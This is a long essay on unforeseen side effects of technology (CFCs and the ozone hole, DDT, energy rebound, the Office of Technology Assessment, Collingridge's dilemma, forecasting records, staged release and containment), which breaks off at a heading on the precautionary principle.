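In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the October ozone layer above their station at Halley Bay had thinned to about two-thirds of its thickness in earlier decades. Models had not predicted this *ozone hole* because they included reactions between gases but left out reactions on the surfaces of icy cloud particles. During the polar winter, those surface reactions turn harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones. NASA's satellite had also recorded the low values, so the evidence had been available for a few years, but the satellite's software had marked those readings as probable errors.

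The ozone hole also behaved much like the threshold case. Factories had been making CFCs for half a century before the hole became noticeable around 1980, when chlorine in the Antarctic stratosphere reached roughly three times its natural level.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It first required industrial countries to halve their production of the main CFCs, and later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out. About two weeks after the signing, the first results from research flights through the Antarctic ozone hole strongly implicated chlorine. The negotiators had acted knowing that CFCs could plausibly destroy ozone and that the hole existed, but before anyone had firmly connected the two. Every country has since ratified the treaty.

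The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the last full scientific assessment, from 2022, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. Reports on the 2026 season, including The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) and Fakti.bg's *The Ozone Hole over Antarctica Reached a Record Size*, put the Antarctic date in the 2070s. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

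The size of the ozone hole varies from year to year, so the decline in ozone-destroying chemicals is better evidence that the treaty works. Ozone loss in the 2025 hole peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of winds that traps cold air over the Antarctic. A NASA scientist quoted by The Pulse of NH estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak. In the Antarctic stratosphere, these chemicals have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared.

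### DDT and the rebound effect

The American biologist Rachel Carson had already made such side effects a public issue with *Silent Spring* (1962), a book about pesticides, especially DDT. The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects, and by 1959 Americans were using about 36,000 tonnes of it a year.

DDT breaks down slowly and builds up in fat, so animals high in the food chain accumulate the DDT their prey has eaten. In a salt marsh on Long Island, George Woodwell and colleagues (1967) found 0.04 parts per million in plankton and 75 in a gull, nearly 1,900 times as much. That year, Derek Ratcliffe reported that the eggshells of British peregrine falcons had become about 19 per cent lighter since the 1940s. Later studies found that peregrine populations generally declined once their shells had thinned by about 17 per cent. Residues grew with each spraying, but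 falcon numbers fell only after the residues passed a threshold. A farmer who tested DDT on one field would have seen that it killed insects but noticed no harm to birds.

DDT also had very large benefits. It was largely responsible for the fall in Sri Lanka's malaria cases from nearly 3 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963, though the disease came back after the spraying stopped.

With energy, the side effect comes from behaviour. When a machine becomes more efficient, using it becomes cheaper, so people use it more and lose part of the expected saving. Economists call this the *rebound effect* and measure it as a share:

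rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose a woman drives 10,000 kilometres a year in a car that needs 8 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres. A new car needs only 6, so she expects to save 200 litres a year. Because driving is cheaper, she drives an extra 333 kilometres a year and burns 20 litres more than expected. She therefore saves 180 litres, a rebound of 10 per cent.

Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender (2007) estimated a long-run rebound of about 22 per cent for American motorists between 1966 and 2001. At the incomes and fuel prices of 1997 to 2001, their estimate was about 11 per cent, probably because fuel had become a smaller share of the cost of driving. In a review for the UK Energy Research Centre the same year, Steve Sorrell concluded that the rebound for household energy use in rich countries was generally below 30 per cent.

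These figures cover only the use that became cheaper. A driver who saves money on petrol may spend it on a flight. If millions of drivers buy less petrol, its price falls and other people burn more of it. One driver's savings are too small to affect the price. Paul Brockway and colleagues (2021) reviewed estimates for whole economies and concluded that rebound may wipe out more than half of the expected savings. That figure is much less certain, since the studies had to model how an entire economy would have developed without the improvement.

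### Who has a reason to look

Studying a possible side effect also becomes more worthwhile as a product spreads, because one study can serve every copy sold. The manufacturer with 1,000 considerations was right to skip each of them at the stated odds, but higher sales can justify a study. In another invented example, a product has a 1 per cent chance of an overlooked effect that would cost 2 per unit. A study costing 10,000 would show whether the effect exists before the product goes on sale, and the maker could then remove it at no extra cost. With *N* units, the study prevents an expected harm of 0.01 × 2 × *N*, or 0.02*N*, which exceeds the cost of the study when *N* is above 500,000.

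That calculation covers society as a whole. If the maker bears only 1 per cent of any harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and strangers bear the rest, the study saves the maker an expected 0.0002*N* and pays for itself only above 50 million units.

| Units sold | Expected harm the study prevents | Maker's share of it | Worth 10,000 to society? | Worth 10,000 to the maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
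| 100,000 | 2,000 | 20 | no | no |
| 500,000 | 10,000 | 100 | break-even | no |
| 5 million | 100,000 | 1,000 | yes | no |
| 50 million | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | yes | break-even |

A maker that sells between 500,000 and 50 million units and considers only its own costs will calculate correctly that it should skip a study that society needs. If it sells 5 million units and the effect turns out to exist, the damage comes to 10 million, a thousand times the price of the study. A law that made the maker pay for all the harm would lower its break-even point for the study to 500,000 units.

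Delay weakens the incentive further. If the harm arrives after 40 years and people discount future costs at 5 per cent a year, a cost of 2 counts as about 0.28 today. Society's break-even point rises to about 3.5 million units, and the maker's to about 350 million. The calculation also requires a sales forecast, and by the time a maker knows it will sell 50 million units, the product may be hard to change. Someone must also have thought of the effect to give it a 1 per cent chance, and in 1928 nobody had thought that CFCs might affect ozone.

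In an essay for Bocconi University, Joel Mokyr observes that even after the harm comes to light, whoever causes it has no reason to pay for a remedy when the costs fall on a large population, so regulators or courts have to force them to. He adds that economists have probably overstated past productivity growth because they treated things like clean air as free inputs.

### Jonas, Kranzberg and Tenner

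The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, that older ethics dealt with acts whose effects were close by, such as cheating a customer or helping a neighbour, so people didn't need science to behave well. The effects of modern technology accumulate across the planet and over centuries, so each generation acts in conditions that earlier actions have altered. Jonas concluded that people now have a duty to find out the distant effects of what they do, even though their power to act has outgrown their power to predict. Where human survival might be at stake, he wanted decision-makers to give bad forecasts more weight than good ones.

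This rule gives clear advice when only one option has a frightening forecast, but much less clear advice when both do. Synthetic fertiliser causes algal blooms and dead zones in coastal waters, but giving it up suddenly would threaten an enormous number of lives. According to Bocconi University's essay, synthetic fertiliser supplied half the nutrients in the world's crops by 2000.

The American historian Melvin Kranzberg published six "laws" of technology in 1986. The first is that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral. He meant that the same technology can have different results in different circumstances. His main example was DDT, which rich countries were banning while India used it to cut malaria from an estimated 100 million cases a year to 15,000. He also wrote that many problems arise when people use apparently benign technologies on a massive scale. Mokyr complains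 that Kranzberg never fully explained which circumstances decide the outcome. Kranzberg came closest in his fourth law, that non-technical factors take precedence in technology policy decisions. Because the first law allows for good, bad and mixed results, no case could refute it, and it is useful mainly as advice to consider a technology's circumstances as well as the technology itself.

In *Why Things Bite Back* (1996), Edward Tenner, another American historian, distinguished ordinary side effects from *revenge effects*, in which a technology undermines its own purpose. Hair loss from a cancer treatment is a side effect, but a new cancer caused by the treatment is a revenge effect. Air-conditioned underground trains are a milder case, since they cool the passengers on board but heat the platforms where others wait. Tenner thought modern technology had replaced many sudden disasters with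 slow, chronic problems that need constant attention.

In a later essay, *A World of Unintended Consequences*, Tenner claims that unintended consequences tend to outnumber intended ones. This is hard to test because nobody has a rule for counting consequences. A spray can, for example, cools the hand that holds it, hisses, and leaves a ring on the shelf, and an observer could extend the list indefinitely. Counting only the consequences that matter would help, but people disagree about which ones matter. Tenner suggests that case studies may suit the subject better than grand theories.

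### Van der Leeuw's argument

Van der Leeuw (2019) offers a grand theory in *Defining the Challenge*, a chapter of his book *Social Sustainability, Past and Future* (2020). It develops his view that people act on incomplete mental models. A *dimension* is one respect in which a system can vary, such as rainfall, soil depth or the price of grain. The environment has a practically unlimited number of dimensions, but people perceive only a few. Their actions therefore also change the environment in ways they don't perceive, and what they had learned then fits it less well.

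Van der Leeuw argues that when people deal with the dangers they meet often, they create unfamiliar dangers that appear rarely. In the western Netherlands, for example, people first built mounds to stay dry during seasonal floods, and later enclosed whole areas with levees. The small, frequent floods stopped, but the levees exposed far more land to a rare large one. In this theory, unknown long-term risks accumulate until a society cannot deal with all of them at once, which produces a crisis.

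The first part of the argument is well supported. For example, the makers of CFCs checked for fire and poisoning risks, but the gas affected the upper atmosphere. Van der Leeuw also cites research suggesting that people can hold only about five to nine items in mind at a time. This limit matters less than it may seem, because a person with a notebook can consider hundreds of items one after another, and groups can consider more, as he acknowledges. Time and cost limit people more than memory does.

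Van der Leeuw's claims about growth and crisis are conjectures. He writes that knowledge of a system may grow linearly or even geometrically while unexpected consequences grow exponentially. But geometric growth is exponential growth measured at regular intervals, so if knowledge grows geometrically, consequences outgrow it only if their rate is higher. He infers the difference from the gap in dimensions, without counting either knowledge or consequences. He also qualifies his claim that the accumulation of unintended consequences triggers crises with "in my opinion". In *The evolution of knowledge processing and the sustainability conundrum*, Grumbach and van der Leeuw (2021) claim only that the mismatch between perception and action "might be a decisive element" in the failure to live sustainably.

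The shift towards rare dangers is plausible but difficult to test. A flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, and no flood there since has killed nearly as many. We would expect the same record whether the newer defences had made the country safer or had replaced many small floods with one enormous flood that has not happened yet.

Whether problems accumulate also depends on how fast people solve them. Suppose a society creates 100 new problems every year. If it solves a tenth of its backlog each year, the backlog will settle at 1,000. If it can never solve more than 90 problems a year, the backlog will grow by at least 10 a year. Van der Leeuw's crisis requires something like the second case, in which society can't solve problems as fast as it creates them.

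### Perverse effects, lucky accidents and repair

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that people invoked this kind of failure far too readily. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he examined the *perversity thesis*, the claim that an attempt to improve society will worsen the problem it targets. Opponents of the French Revolution, the extension of the vote and the welfare state had all used it. Hirschman accepted that perverse effects sometimes occur, but they are only one extreme kind of unintended consequence. Writers who treat all unintended consequences as perverse confidently predict failure when they only have reason to be uncertain.

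Energy use illustrates his point. A rebound of 20 or even 60 per cent still leaves part of the saving. Efficiency is perverse only when the rebound exceeds 100 per cent and people use more energy than before, as the British economist William Stanley Jevons believed had happened with coal in the nineteenth century. Someone who cites a rebound of 20 per cent as proof that efficiency is useless makes the mistake Hirschman described. His book is about how people argue, so it is not evidence of how often large actions do harm.

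Lists of technological failures have a similar problem. The Consilience Project describes leaded petrol, asbestos, thalidomide and DDT, then suggests that people misjudge the total effects of most technologies. Because it chose these cases for their harm, they show that terrible mistakes happen in many industries, but not what share of technologies turn out as badly.

Hirschman also argued, in *Development Projects Observed* (1967), that a "hiding hand" sometimes helps planners by concealing a project's difficulties. They begin something they would otherwise have refused, then find solutions they didn't know they were capable of. Tenner gives the example of the Sydney Opera House, which exceeded its budget by 1,300 per cent but became a bargain once it was Australia's unofficial icon. Bent Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein tested the idea in 2016 on 2,062 projects and found that benefits had exceeded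 the forecast by more than costs had in only 22 per cent of them. In the rest, planners had been too optimistic about the balance of costs and benefits.

The treaty that phased out CFCs to protect the ozone layer had the larger side benefit of slowing global warming, because CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases.

A stronger objection to the pessimists is that people have become better at repairing harm. Mokyr argues that humans, unlike the sorcerer's apprentice, learn from and correct their mistakes, and that fixing one technology with another has worked more often than not. He offers no count, but some repairs are impressive. The average level of lead in the blood of American children under six fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to less than 1 in the 2010s, mainly because refiners removed lead from petrol. The repair came too late for the children of earlier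 decades, and the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars did so in 2021, a century after Midgley first added lead to it.

Mokyr acknowledges that some effects are harder to repair than others. A city or country can deal with a local harm alone, but a global one requires many governments to cooperate. Some harms adapt to the remedy, as when insects evolve resistance to a pesticide. A remedy can also have side effects. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to limit those too.

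Side effects are difficult to repair in large part because of how far a technology has spread. Grumbach and van der Leeuw cite the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the United States, which opened in 1940 and collapsed a few months later, when a moderate wind set off a self-reinforcing twisting motion. No person died, and the phenomenon soon entered engineering textbooks. Engineers learned about it from a single bridge, within months, and could build the next one differently. CFCs, by contrast, were used in products all over the world for more than 40 years before anyone saw the danger, and nobody can retrieve the gases from the atmosphere. CFC-12 was the most common CFC refrigerant, and about two-thirds of what leaked from refrigerators in 1987 remains in the atmosphere.

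## Attempts to know the effects in advance (1972 to 2026)

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The makers of CFCs tested them only for flammability and toxicity. In 1972, two years before Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs, the United States Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to study the wider effects of new technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the agency's basic job was to give Congress "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology.

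Members of Congress wanted their own source of advice. In 1963, Senator Edward Bartlett had complained that committees judging a scientific programme often relied on the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money. The new Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and committee chairs could request studies. OTA stopped making policy recommendations after its first assessment, according to Statecraft's interview about its design, *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*.

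One of OTA's studies is easy to check because it concerned something the government counts every year. Two congressional committees wanted to know how electronic mail would affect the Postal Service. For *Implications of Electronic Mail and Message Systems for the U.S. Postal Service* (1982), OTA staff and contractors built computer models, and a panel that included postal, union, business and consumer representatives reviewed them.

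The models started with the growth of ordinary mail, usually 2 or 3 per cent a year, and subtracted the letters and payments that electronic systems would replace. OTA counted as mail any message that would be sent electronically but printed for a postal worker to deliver. It then estimated how many workers the remaining mail would require. In the study's summary, OTA concluded that mail would probably peak within ten years and fall below its 1981 level of 110 billion pieces during the 1990s.

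| | OTA's projection for 2000 | Actual figure for 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of mail | 70 to 110 billion | 208 billion |
| Postal workforce, compared with 1980 | 20 to 25 per cent smaller | about 18 per cent larger |

Mail volume did not peak until 2006 and first fell below its 1981 level in 2025, according to Postal Service (USPS) records. OTA expected electronic systems to take mostly first-class mail, which includes letters, bills and cheques, but first-class volume peaked in 2001, at 69 per cent above its 1981 level (USPS, 2026). The workforce figure for 2000, from USPS's *Number of Postal Employees Since 1926* (2026), covers only career employees, while OTA's 1980 figure included part-time staff, so the real increase may have been larger. Congress's auditors, the GAO, made a similar mistake in *Implications of Electronic Mail for the Postal Service's Work Force* (1981), which projected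 that the Postal Service might need about 200,000 fewer full-time workers by 2000.

If mail had grown by 3 per cent a year from 1981 and lost nothing to computers, it would have reached about 193 billion pieces in 2000. The actual total was higher. Some letters and payments had moved to computers by then, but other mail more than replaced them. Over half the growth came from outside first-class mail, much of it from advertising, which computerised mailing lists made easier to target. OTA had based its growth rates on past decades, so they could not reflect the mail that computers would generate.

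OTA did better on electronic messages delivered on paper. The electronics company RCA had predicted 25 billion a year after two decades, and OTA advised planning for 7 to 17 billion, which was still far too many. The Postal Service launched its own version, E-COM, in January 1982 and closed it in 1985. According to the Postal Record's *E-COM* (2023), customers had to send at least 200 messages at a time, none longer than two pages.

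OTA had warned that its models were very sensitive to their assumptions and that their precision could mislead. It also knew that higher postage might reduce the volume of mail and so push postage up again, but it said the exact nature of this feedback was unknown. It still gave 70 to 110 billion pieces of mail as the range for "any plausible scenario", and the actual figure was nearly twice the top of that range. One failed forecast is not enough to judge how accurate OTA was across the roughly 750 reports, papers and other products it issued.

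Critics called OTA slow, expensive and biased, and thought it duplicated the work of other agencies. A Los Angeles Times article (1989) said the office's policy options had little to do with the real world. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it. GAO later took over some of OTA's role and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

### Collingridge's dilemma

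Although its dates were wrong, the postal study gave a good reason for trying to look ahead. OTA warned that by the time the Postal Service noticed a serious loss of mail, adjusting would be much harder. The British scholar David Collingridge had made the general argument, known as *Collingridge's dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, so many jobs, investments and habits depend on it that change is slow and expensive.

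One of his examples was the car. In the early years of motoring, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from unsealed roads. By the time people understood the damage from exhaust fumes, whole cities had grown up around driving.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, so he advised people to prefer decisions they could correct. A mistake should be quick to discover and do little damage in the meantime, and changing course should be easy.

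Suppose a country may need 1,000 megawatts of new generating capacity over the next ten years. It can order one large power station now for £1 billion, or build up to ten small ones, one a year, for £110 million each. If it needs all the capacity, the small stations cost £100 million more. If it needs only half, it can stop after five, having spent £550 million instead of £1 billion. If these are the only two possibilities, the small stations are cheaper on average whenever the chance of needing only half is above about 18 per cent.

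The government can follow this advice without predicting demand, but it still has to notice the mistake in time. Electricity companies measure demand continuously, but the damage from CFCs stayed hidden for decades, and stopping production did not remove the gas already in the air.

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) that industrial democracies have limited many environmental and safety risks. He argues that this history refutes the extreme version of the dilemma, in which it is always either too early or too late to control a technology. He also finds that people's knowledge of a risk and their control over it both vary a great deal.

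A new technology may do harm in a familiar way. A new engine, for example, gives off gases whose effects scientists already understand, so regulators can limit the gases without knowing much about the engine. Regulators usually act only after millions of polluting cars are on the road, but they tend to catch up. Parson adds that this works only if the environment can withstand the delay.

Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma. Nobody could calculate every route to a meltdown, but a few expert organisations run the plants, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules. Engineers could therefore add several layers of protection without knowing which one they would need. Parson counts this as a success despite Chernobyl. He cites a projection of about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths from that accident, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired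 power in the United States in 2010. He concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of rare disasters.

Governments have even more control over scientific research, because they fund much of it. In the 1970s, biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms while experts assessed the danger. The work resumed under stricter rules, and no catastrophe followed. Parson admits that this may have been due to luck rather than good judgement.

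Society has responded more slowly when scientists had to discover how a technology does harm, as with smog, DDT and CFCs. Researchers needed time to agree, and companies selling the product had a reason to prolong the argument. Harm is also difficult to predict when it depends on how people respond. For example, the prospect of cheap climate engineering might weaken political support for cutting emissions. Vague labels also make regulation harder. "Nanotechnology" covers many unrelated activities, so a law written for all of them could restrict harmless work and miss something dangerous.

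Parson wants official assessments to give more weight to disciplined speculation, including about how people might want to use a new capability. He would also let regulators act on weaker evidence, provided they can tighten or loosen the rules as they learn. This applies Collingridge's advice to regulation, but Parson acknowledges that it would give unelected experts more power. Rules can also become hard to change for the same reason technologies do. A company that has spent heavily on meeting a strict rule may oppose relaxing it, because the rule now keeps out competitors.

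### Why some effects resist prediction

Better science can ease Collingridge's dilemma only if it can supply the missing knowledge in time. Sometimes only data is missing. Nobody could detect CFCs in ordinary air until Lovelock built his instrument, and the well owners in the invented valley didn't know how many wells there were.

More data helps much less when small differences grow rapidly. In 1961, Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reran part of a computer simulation of the weather. He typed in 0.506 from a printout, although the computer had been using 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then became completely different. In a 1963 paper, he showed that a system of only three equations, with no randomness, can behave this way.

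An even simpler case is an imaginary insect population. If *x* is the number of insects this year as a share of the most the land can support, next year's share is 4*x*(1 − *x*). The insects multiply when they are few and have plenty to eat, but when there are many, they run out of food and most die. The table compares two populations that start at almost the same size.

| Year | Starting at 0.300 | Starting at 0.301 |
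|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.069 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

After ten years, one population has almost died out while the other is at 62 per cent of the maximum. On average, the gap between them roughly doubles every year until it is about as large as it can get. Counting the insects ten times as accurately would therefore extend a useful forecast by only three or four years. Weather forecasting has a similar limit, which meteorologists generally put at about two weeks for day-to-day detail.

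A forecaster can also have excellent data and still leave something out of the model. Andrews cites a hospital computer system for ordering treatment that was meant to reduce medical errors. Deaths rose significantly after it was introduced because it did not work as expected in real conditions. If forecasters leave out how hurried staff will use such a system, they will not find the danger by collecting more precise data about the software. This is another example of unawareness, and forecasters cannot calculate how much less accurate it makes their predictions.

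Even when nobody can predict a system's path, its averages and limits may be predictable. Almost any starting number of insects gives a long-run average of 0.5, with about one year in five above 0.9. The share can never exceed 1, because 4*x*(1 − *x*) reaches its maximum of 1 when *x* is one half. A farmer who cannot know whether year ten will be bad can still build a store that would withstand the worst year, or buy insurance priced on the average. Climate scientists cannot say whether it will rain in London on a particular day in 2050, but they can be confident that July will be warmer than January.

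These averages hold only while the rule stays the same, and a new technology may change it. Suppose a pesticide slows the insects' breeding, so that the 4 in the formula becomes 3.2. The population will usually settle into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, averaging about 0.66. Although the insects breed more slowly, their average number rises by nearly a third, because the population no longer grows so large that it crashes. The farmer could have calculated the old average accurately from a century of records, but it would no longer apply.

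### The record of forecasts and foresight

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked a panel of experts to judge these forecasts and published the results in 2002. The panel rated fewer than half as good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communications. Steady improvements in computer chips had given forecasters a reliable trend to follow. In 2013, Shannon Fye and colleagues compared a few hundred technology forecasts with what happened. They found that numerical methods gave more accurate forecasts than opinion did, and that short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

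These studies mostly scored forecasts of whether and when a technology would arrive, which is easier to predict than what people will do with it. OTA correctly expected electronic mail to spread, but misjudged its effect on the post.

Andrews distinguishes *forecasting*, or predicting what will happen and when, from *foresight*, or considering several plausible futures so that people can prepare for them. A foresight exercise can be useful even if most of its scenarios never happen. That makes it hard to judge, because a long enough list of scenarios will include one that comes true.

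Flyvbjerg and Sunstein used a clearer standard to test Hirschman's "hiding hand", the idea that planners can benefit from not seeing a project's difficulties. They compared the forecast costs and benefits of dams, railways, power stations, buildings and other projects with the actual ones. Not seeing the difficulties usually did not help, and on average costs were higher and benefits lower than planners expected.

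Lavagnon Ika, who studies project management, objected in 2018 that this tested a straw man of Hirschman's idea. Hirschman was interested in how people solve unexpected problems, which a comparison of budgets with results does not measure. Such a comparison can also miss benefits that nobody forecast, such as the Sydney Opera House's value as a national symbol. Hirschman's defenders would still need to show that such benefits are common enough to outweigh the losses. The comparison is strong evidence against relying on planners' ignorance to turn out well.

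Many people who develop technology do not systematically try to foresee its effects. For their 2023 study, Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, half of them professors and half doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. All 20 said that considering unintended consequences was important, but none did so proactively. They did it when a grant application or a conference required a statement, or after something had gone wrong. Eighteen had already seen unintended consequences of their own research.

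The interviewees said they had no established method for predicting the effects of their work and that universities rewarded fast publication. Some assumed that research with good aims was unlikely to do harm. Others relied on the ethics boards that approve studies involving people, but under American rules these boards should not consider a study's wider effects on society. One researcher released a demonstration of a language system, expecting few people to try it. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights fixing it.

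The sample was small and not random, so the figures may not apply to computer scientists in general. The interviews also cannot show whether more careful thought beforehand would have prevented the problems. Members of the public found some of these problems quickly, which suggests that a limited trial can reveal things the inventors would not think of.

Two of the researchers, Rock Yuren Pang and Katharina Reinecke, later worked on BLIP, a tool that uses a language model to collect undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. In tests published in 2024, 15 researchers listed more consequences, and more varied ones, with BLIP than from memory or by searching the web. Some found consequences they had never considered. But the test measured only the length and variety of the lists, and the manufacturer's staff who wrote 1,000 memos would also do well by that standard. A stronger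 test would be to keep the lists for several years, then count how many serious effects they included, how many they omitted and how many warnings were false.

Other tests score language models' predictions against what happens. In ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute asks models and people how likely future events are. It grades them with a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Giving an 80 per cent chance to an event that then happens scores 0.04, and lower scores are better. In October 2025, the institute reported scores of 0.081 for people with an exceptional forecasting record and 0.101 for the best model, after adjusting for difficulty. It projected that models might catch up in about a year.

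A good Brier score is evidence of skill at answering questions that someone else has chosen. In 1928, a forecaster could have correctly answered every question Midgley thought to ask about CFCs and still not have foreseen the damage to the ozone layer.

### Anticipatory ethics and failed predictions

*Anticipatory ethics* is the attempt to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to change its design. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, defends this approach for artificial intelligence but concedes that confident predictions about digital technology have a poor record. Some writers expected the internet to trap people in "filter bubbles", where they would see only opinions they already held. Others thought personalised advertising would let companies control people's behaviour, or that computer-generated text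 and images would by themselves destroy democratic institutions. According to the essay, the evidence for each claim turned out to be much weaker or more complicated than predicted.

The essay attributes such failures partly to *technological determinism*, the belief that a technology's own properties determine its effects on society. Those effects also depend on how people repurpose the technology and on laws, businesses and customs. Critics also object on moral grounds that predicting enormous effects helps companies advertise their products and draws attention away from harm already happening. Ethicists who wrote about nanotechnology in the 2000s faced the same complaint.

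In reply, the essay recommends that ethicists keep to futures that people can reasonably understand from present technology and institutions, a range it calls the "technological horizon". Within that range, they should look for features that make good or bad outcomes more likely, without claiming to know the overall result. A designer can remove a dangerous feature without knowing how much harm it would have done. According to the essay, this work is most useful when a technology is improving quickly, could spread soon after its invention, might turn out very well or very badly, and can still be influenced.

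Assuming that institutions stay roughly fixed makes the analysis manageable, but a widespread technology may change them. In the village where most households bought cars, the harm came from the shop closing. An analyst who assumed the shop would stay open would have missed it. The method is therefore weakest for effects that appear only after people have reorganised their lives around a technology.

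The essay's main success story is the warning that computer programs trained on past decisions could discriminate against minorities. Researchers demonstrated the bias early, proposed ways to reduce it and argued against using systems that nobody could fix. The essay credits them with keeping the harm smaller than readers of their work might have feared. This may be right, but when a harm fails to appear after a warning, the warning may have prevented it, as in Merton's self-defeating predictions, or the danger may have been small all along. The essay favors the first explanation for biased programs and something closer to the second for filter bubbles.

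Comparing people who acted on a warning with people who didn't can help separate the two explanations. Before 2000, engineers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and might fail when 99 became 00. The United States spent about 100 billion dollars on the problem, by one official estimate, and had few serious failures. But Italy, which had prepared much less, also had few. This suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary, though Italy may have depended less on old systems and benefited from software that companies had already repaired elsewhere.

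## Attempts to limit effects nobody has foreseen (1945 to 2026)

People can limit an effect without predicting its cause. An electrician who fits a fuse in a plug doesn't know whether a mouse may one day chew through the cable or water may get into the toaster, but in either case the fuse melts before the current can heat the wire enough to start a fire. Somebody first had to learn that too much current starts fires, however, and because the fuse limits only the current, it won't stop the toaster from burning someone's hand.

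Most attempts to limit unforeseen effects keep one quantity low, such as the number of people exposed, regardless of what might raise it.

### Small steps and staged release

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) for *piecemeal social engineering*, which reforms one institution at a time, over attempts to rebuild a whole society according to a plan. If a government reforms only health insurance and gets it wrong, the damage is limited and fairly easy to repair. The government can also tell what caused the problem, which is much harder when it has changed everything at once.

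Small steps limit the damage from one mistake, provided the damage becomes visible before the next step and doesn't jump at some threshold. They take longer, and some changes can't be made gradually. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night in September 1967, because a gradual switch would have put oncoming vehicles on the same side of the road.

Staged release applies the same idea to products. A company gives a new drug to a few dozen people, then to hundreds, then to thousands, and stops if something goes wrong. This limits how many people an unexpected effect can harm before anyone notices it. A statistical rule of thumb is that if none of *n* people in a trial suffers a particular effect, the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n* with 95 per cent confidence. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases is therefore consistent with a rate of up to 1 in 1,000. At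 that rate, the drug could harm 10,000 people if 10 million took it.

RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in babies, went on sale in the United States in 1998. In the trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated babies had developed a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference could easily have been due to chance. After hundreds of thousands of babies had received the vaccine, researchers found that it caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated babies, and the maker withdrew it in 1999. The makers of two later vaccines each enrolled more than 60,000 babies in a trial, and the first went on sale in the United States in 2006. Meanwhile, the virus went on killing several hundred thousand young children a year, mostly in poor countries, where RotaShield would probably have saved far more children than it harmed.

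The rule of thumb also assumes that one person's risk doesn't depend on how many others use the product, which isn't true of the wells in the invented valley.

### Reversibility and containment

Reversibility limits how long a mistake lasts. Collingridge's dilemma was partly an argument for choices that people can undo, and the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had shown in 1974 how to value such choices. Suppose a dam across a canyon is worth 60 if the canyon holds nothing else of value, but causes a net loss of 40 if it holds something valuable, and the chances are even. Building now is worth 10 on average. Waiting a year for a survey, then building only if it finds nothing of value, is worth 30. The planners should wait unless a year's delay costs more than 20.

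This calculation assumes that the survey will reveal whatever matters. If the surveyors look for rare plants but the canyon's value lies in something they have never thought of, the country pays for the delay without learning what that value is.

Stopping an activity doesn't always undo its effects, either. In 1935, Australian scientists imported about 100 cane toads to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to the beetles, but their poison kills native animals that eat them. Australia could easily stop importing toads, but those already there kept breeding and have since reached an estimated 200 million.

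Physical containment limits what escapes, whatever happens inside. The operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood their reactor for more than two hours, but the concrete building around it kept in most of the dangerous material. The 2 million people living nearby received an average radiation dose smaller than that from a chest X-ray. Chernobyl's reactor had no comparable building. Containment costs money, and it fails if an accident exceeds what the structure can withstand.

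Engineers often use a forecast to choose that strength. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion, but it turned into extra fuel. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone, a limit that failed because it relied on the wrong forecast.

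### The precautionary principle

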